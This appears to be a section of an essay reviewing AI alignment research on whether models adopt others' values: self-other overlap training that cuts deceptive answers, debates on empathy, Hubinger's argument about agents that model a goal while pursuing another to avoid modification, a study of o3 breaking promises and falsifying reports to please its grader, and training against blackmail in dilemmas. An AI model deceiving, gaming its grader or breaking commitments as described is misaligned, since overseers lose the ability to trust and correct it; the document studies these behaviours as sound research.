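Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, intervened inside the network instead. They define self-other overlap as how similar a model's internal representations are when it reasons about itself and about others in similar situations. To increase it in a language model, they wrote pairs of prompts. In one, the model plans to steal an object and has to suggest a room to itself. In the other, Bob plans to steal it and the model has to suggest a room to Bob. Training then reduces the difference between the activations $A$ that the two prompts produce at one layer of the network:

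$$L = \operatorname{MSE}(A_{\text{self}},\, A_{\text{other}})$$

In the test, the model is in a house with Bob, a burglar. Both want to steal an expensive object, and Bob asks which room it is in. Pointing to the room with the cheap object counts as deception. These are the rates of deceptive answers:

| Model | Before training | Asked to be honest | After training | After training, in a treasure-hunt story |
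|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 73.6% | 73.2% | 17.3% | 99.7% |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion | 100% | 100% | 9.4% | 0% |
| CalmeRys, 78 billion | 100% | 100% | 2.7% | 0% |

Before training, all three models deceived Bob about 100% of the time in the treasure-hunt story, so the effect of training carried over completely in the two larger models and hardly at all in the smallest.

Critics on the forum LessWrong objected to the study's methods and controls. Vaiana replied that the paper aimed to establish whether overlap training can remove deception under its own test conditions, and did not claim that the method beats others. Another suggestion was that the activations from the self-directed, honest prompts simply dominate after training. Vaiana answered that this is in some sense the intended result.

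That answer is fair if the aim is honesty, but it is weaker evidence that the model has taken up Bob's goal. A model choosing a room for itself picks the one with the expensive object, which Bob also wants, so it would give him the same answer if it processed his question as its own. If Bob wanted the cheap object, a model that had adopted his goal would send him to it, while a model that had only merged the two questions might not. The researchers checked that the models could still report where Bob thinks an object is when his belief differs from theirs. Accuracy stayed at 100% for the two smaller models and fell to 95.2% for the largest. However, the models could pass this test of beliefs without distinguishing Bob's wishes from their own.

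Carauleanu and colleagues also trained simulated agents by reinforcement learning. A blue agent knew which of two landmarks was the real goal, and a red agent followed it around. Blue earned a reward when red came close to the fake landmark, so it learned to lead red there. They then added the overlap loss for 10,000 episodes while keeping the reward for deception. Afterwards, blue behaved much more like an agent that had never been rewarded for deceiving.

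This resembles the costly test, since blue gave up reward it could have earned by trapping red. But the overlap loss pushed blue to do so. It penalised the difference between blue's activations when red was out of sight and its activations when the researchers placed red in view. An agent trained this way learns to react less to red's presence. It may stop leading red astray because it takes less notice of red, which would also make it worse at helping red.

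For future work, Carauleanu and colleagues propose increasing the overlap between a model's representations of its own preferences and of its user's. This would come closer to getting the model to adopt the user's values, but the loss would fall equally whether the model's preferences moved towards the user's or the model came to represent the user as wanting whatever the model wants.

### Whether concern needs a mechanism of its own

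Neuroscience inspired overlap training. In studies cited by Carauleanu and colleagues, people who had performed extreme acts of altruism showed more overlap than usual between their brain's responses to their own distress and to other people's, while people with psychopathic traits showed less overlap in their responses to pain. These are correlations, so concern for others may cause the overlap rather than result from it.

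Millidge (2023), in *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models*, argues that empathy follows from the way brains learn, which makes their representations of self and other overlap. A brain can't experience the reward of every situation, so it learns to predict rewards from a compressed representation of the world. In that representation, "I am eating chocolate" and "my friend is eating chocolate" lie close together. A reward model trained on the first may therefore predict some reward for the second, so an agent with purely selfish rewards could come to value another's pleasure.

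Byrnes replies in *Against empathy-by-default* that the brain would soon correct this mistake. Someone who dislikes tofu may expect to dislike feta because it looks similar, but tasting it corrects that expectation. Similarly, each time the friend eats chocolate, the brain predicts a reward, no chocolate arrives, and the prediction shrinks. If each disappointment reduces the prediction by a tenth, a predicted reward of 1 falls to about 0.12 after 20 disappointments. Byrnes accepts that some spillover may occur briefly in early childhood. On this account, lasting concern needs a dedicated, evolved mechanism that either produces it directly or protects the overlap from correction.

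The grid experiment fits this argument fairly well. The agent with ordinary rewards stopped following the caregiver's wishes once doing so no longer earned reward. The other agent continued because the researchers had built in a mechanism for this and had stopped training the reward model, so that it could not be corrected.

One commenter on Byrnes's post suggested that the right upbringing might be enough to make an agent value others' well-being. Young social animals depend on others for food and safety, so others' well-being predicts their own, and a learned reward model that assigned value to it would be accurate. Byrnes answered that people drop most of what they learn in childhood when their circumstances change. For example, driving was forbidden and dangerous for Byrnes as a child, but Byrnes began driving without hesitation on reaching the legal age.

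Shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed in 2022, is a stronger reply. According to the theory, reward strengthens whatever patterns of thought led up to it, and an agent's values are these patterns rather than its estimates of future reward. A child might become fond of a friend partly because the friend shares sweets. The fondness then influences what the child does, including whom to spend time with, so the child may avoid experiences that would undo it. This is plausible for an agent that can foresee how an experience will change it. The ordinary agent in the grid had no such foresight and couldn't avoid being retrained, so its quick unlearning is only weak evidence against shard theory. But no one has shown that this process occurs in the kinds of agents that play Overcooked or Hanabi.

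People can also understand feelings without sharing them. Byrnes gives the example of someone who is very good at imagining a victim's point of view and uses that skill to capture and torture the victim. A commenter gives a milder example of a player who turns a losing game around at the last minute and enjoys picturing the opponent's dismay. Byrnes thinks this kind of simulation arises by default because it is useful, but can accompany any motive. Carauleanu and colleagues also cite research showing that people with psychopathic traits are more likely to deceive and manipulate others, and manipulating someone takes at least some grasp of what that person thinks and wants. In humans, then, better modelling of others does not seem to lead automatically to concern for them.

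### Whether modelling outpaces internalising

In most of the games described earlier, training does not push the agent to value its partner's goals for their own sake. Hubinger and colleagues argue that even if designers reward the partner's success, an agent that starts with a different objective may learn to model the rewarded goal before training has changed its own objective to match. If the agent also has a reason to comply, such as avoiding modification, it will then stop making mistakes. Because training corrects an agent through its mistakes, the agent's own objective would stay largely unchanged.

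Suppose, for example, that the agent starts out making a mistake in every episode, and its improving model of the goal halves the rate of mistakes every 100 episodes. It will then make about 145 mistakes in total, each followed by a correction. If each correction closes 0.1% of the remaining gap between the agent's objective and the rewarded one, about 87% of the original gap will remain after all the corrections, compared with almost none if each closes 5%.

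The outcome therefore depends on how fast the agent learns compared with how strongly training corrects it. Hubinger and colleagues point out that an agent with memory that lasts across episodes could build its model quickly, while gradient descent adjusts the agent only slightly after any one mistake. A correction may not even improve the agent's objective, since it could instead make the agent better at planning and so less likely to be caught. They also expect the surviving objective to match the rewarded one poorly, because many objectives produce the same behaviour as the rewarded one in training, but most of them produce different behaviour elsewhere.

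Hubinger and colleagues' main counter-argument is that pursuing an internalised goal takes less computation. An agent that only models the goal has to keep working out what it is, and a deceptive agent also has to look for a safe moment to defect. If computing time is limited, training may therefore favour the internalised goal, though on hard tasks this extra work could be small compared with the task itself. A preference for short descriptions favours modelling, because an agent that can look up the goal in its surroundings doesn't have to store all of it. The same preference could favour an agent whose objective points to its model of the goal, which also counts as value uptake. But they doubt that training would often produce such an agent, because the agent first needs a good model of the goal, and a deceptive agent with that model performs just as well.

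They call this analysis speculative. It also assumes an agent that knows it is in training and has aims that extend beyond the next update, and there is no sign of either in the small networks trained on Overcooked. Language models are better candidates. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger (2025) considers most current ones pretty well aligned but remains very worried about future ones.

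### Siding with the grader

When a language model is trained with reinforcement learning, the grader, an automated process that scores its answers, is something like a partner. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that pursues high scores behaves just like one that shares the developers' aims, so observers can't tell the two apart from behaviour. The same difficulty arises in a shared-reward game.

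Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, got round it by changing what models believe about the grader. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts. For one copy, these described a grader that prefers some feature, such as double quotation marks in code, and an authority such as the developers that prefers the opposite. For the other copy, the preferences were the other way round. The invented documents covered only what each party prefers and not how AI models behave, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate. The researchers then measured the gap between the two copies' behaviour:

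$$\text{gap} = \ln\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} - \ln\frac{p_2}{1-p_2}$$

Here $p_1$ is the share of answers with the feature from the copy that learned the grader prefers it, and $p_2$ is the share from the other copy. A positive gap means the model's answers favor the grader's preference. The two preferences have to conflict because models tended to generalize one authority's taste to everyone.

The team first tested the method on models they had trained to please a known authority. The method mostly identified the right authority, but a model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader in three of four sets of tasks.

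They then tested four successive versions of OpenAI's o3 from a capabilities-focused training run that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the later versions sided more with the grader over users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. When the conflict was between two of these others, the balance between the two sides changed much less. The trend was clear in two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed in the other two.

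In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a file-editing tool, and could finish its task only by breaking the promise:

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader wants the task finished and the leadership wants honesty | Broke the promise, believing the reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

By the same formula, the gap grew from about 0.7 to 4.2. The late version had broken its promise about as often before it read any invented documents, so the large change came from believing that the grader rewards honesty. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports, showed the same pattern.

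This is close to the test that alters a partner model, and the model's choices changed along with its beliefs. It is also an unusually clear case of an agent modelling a preference without holding it. In one transcript, the late version recalled that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure. It then reasoned that the grader would run unit tests, and broke its promise. The researchers chose this transcript for its clarity, so it isn't typical, but the overall rates fit the same pattern.

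The study doesn't establish that o3 has adopted the grader's preferences as its own. Højmark and colleagues say that their measure can't distinguish a model that wants approval for its own sake from one that uses approval to protect some other goal. Training had also rewarded the model for satisfying graders, so its behaviour may be a well-practised strategy. They cite a more direct experiment in which Anthropic steered its model Claude Fable 5 away from its internal representation of the grader, which changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training. This confirms that the model uses that representation, but it doesn't establish the motive either.

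### Teaching a model values

Developers can also try to train values in directly. Anthropic does this with a constitution, a document that sets out how its model Claude should behave and why. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, compared several ways of teaching it. Their main tests were fictional dilemmas in which an AI could achieve its assigned goal through blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. These are the results for Claude Sonnet 4:

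| Further training | Amount of text, in tokens | Misaligned choices in the dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI also explains its ethical reasons | 30 million | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | 1% |
| Conversations in which the AI advises a person facing a dilemma | 3 million | About 1% |

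Training on examples of good behaviour achieved little unless the examples included reasons. The advice conversations worked best for their size, even though the person faces the dilemma and the AI only gives advice. They also gave the best overall result on a broader automated check for misaligned behaviour, outperforming near-copies of the original test. In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The benefit of the documents persisted through later reinforcement learning.

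In these dilemmas the model gives up its assigned goal to behave well, in situations unlike its training examples. The results are therefore better evidence that it has adopted the values than good behaviour in a shared-reward game would be. However, Kutasov and colleagues found that models answered "what does Claude think?" and "what do you think?" differently, and the gap remained even in the later Claude Opus 4.5. A model can evidently learn what Claude is supposed to value without fully answering as Claude. Kutasov and colleagues also don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat in training tasks that reward cheating.

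Lindsey (2026), a researcher at Anthropic, writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The results in the table are compatible with this because they come from the methods that worked best on a particular set of tests. Lindsey adds that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so their stated reasons are becoming less reliable evidence of why they behaved well.

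A model that wants its grader's approval could also pass these dilemmas if it suspected that someone was grading its ethics. Højmark and colleagues tested versions of o3 that had no safety training, so we can't tell from their results how a model trained on the constitution would respond. Researchers could take a constitution-trained model, train it further on documents describing a grader that rewards blackmail and developers who abhor it, then see whether the model still refuses to blackmail.
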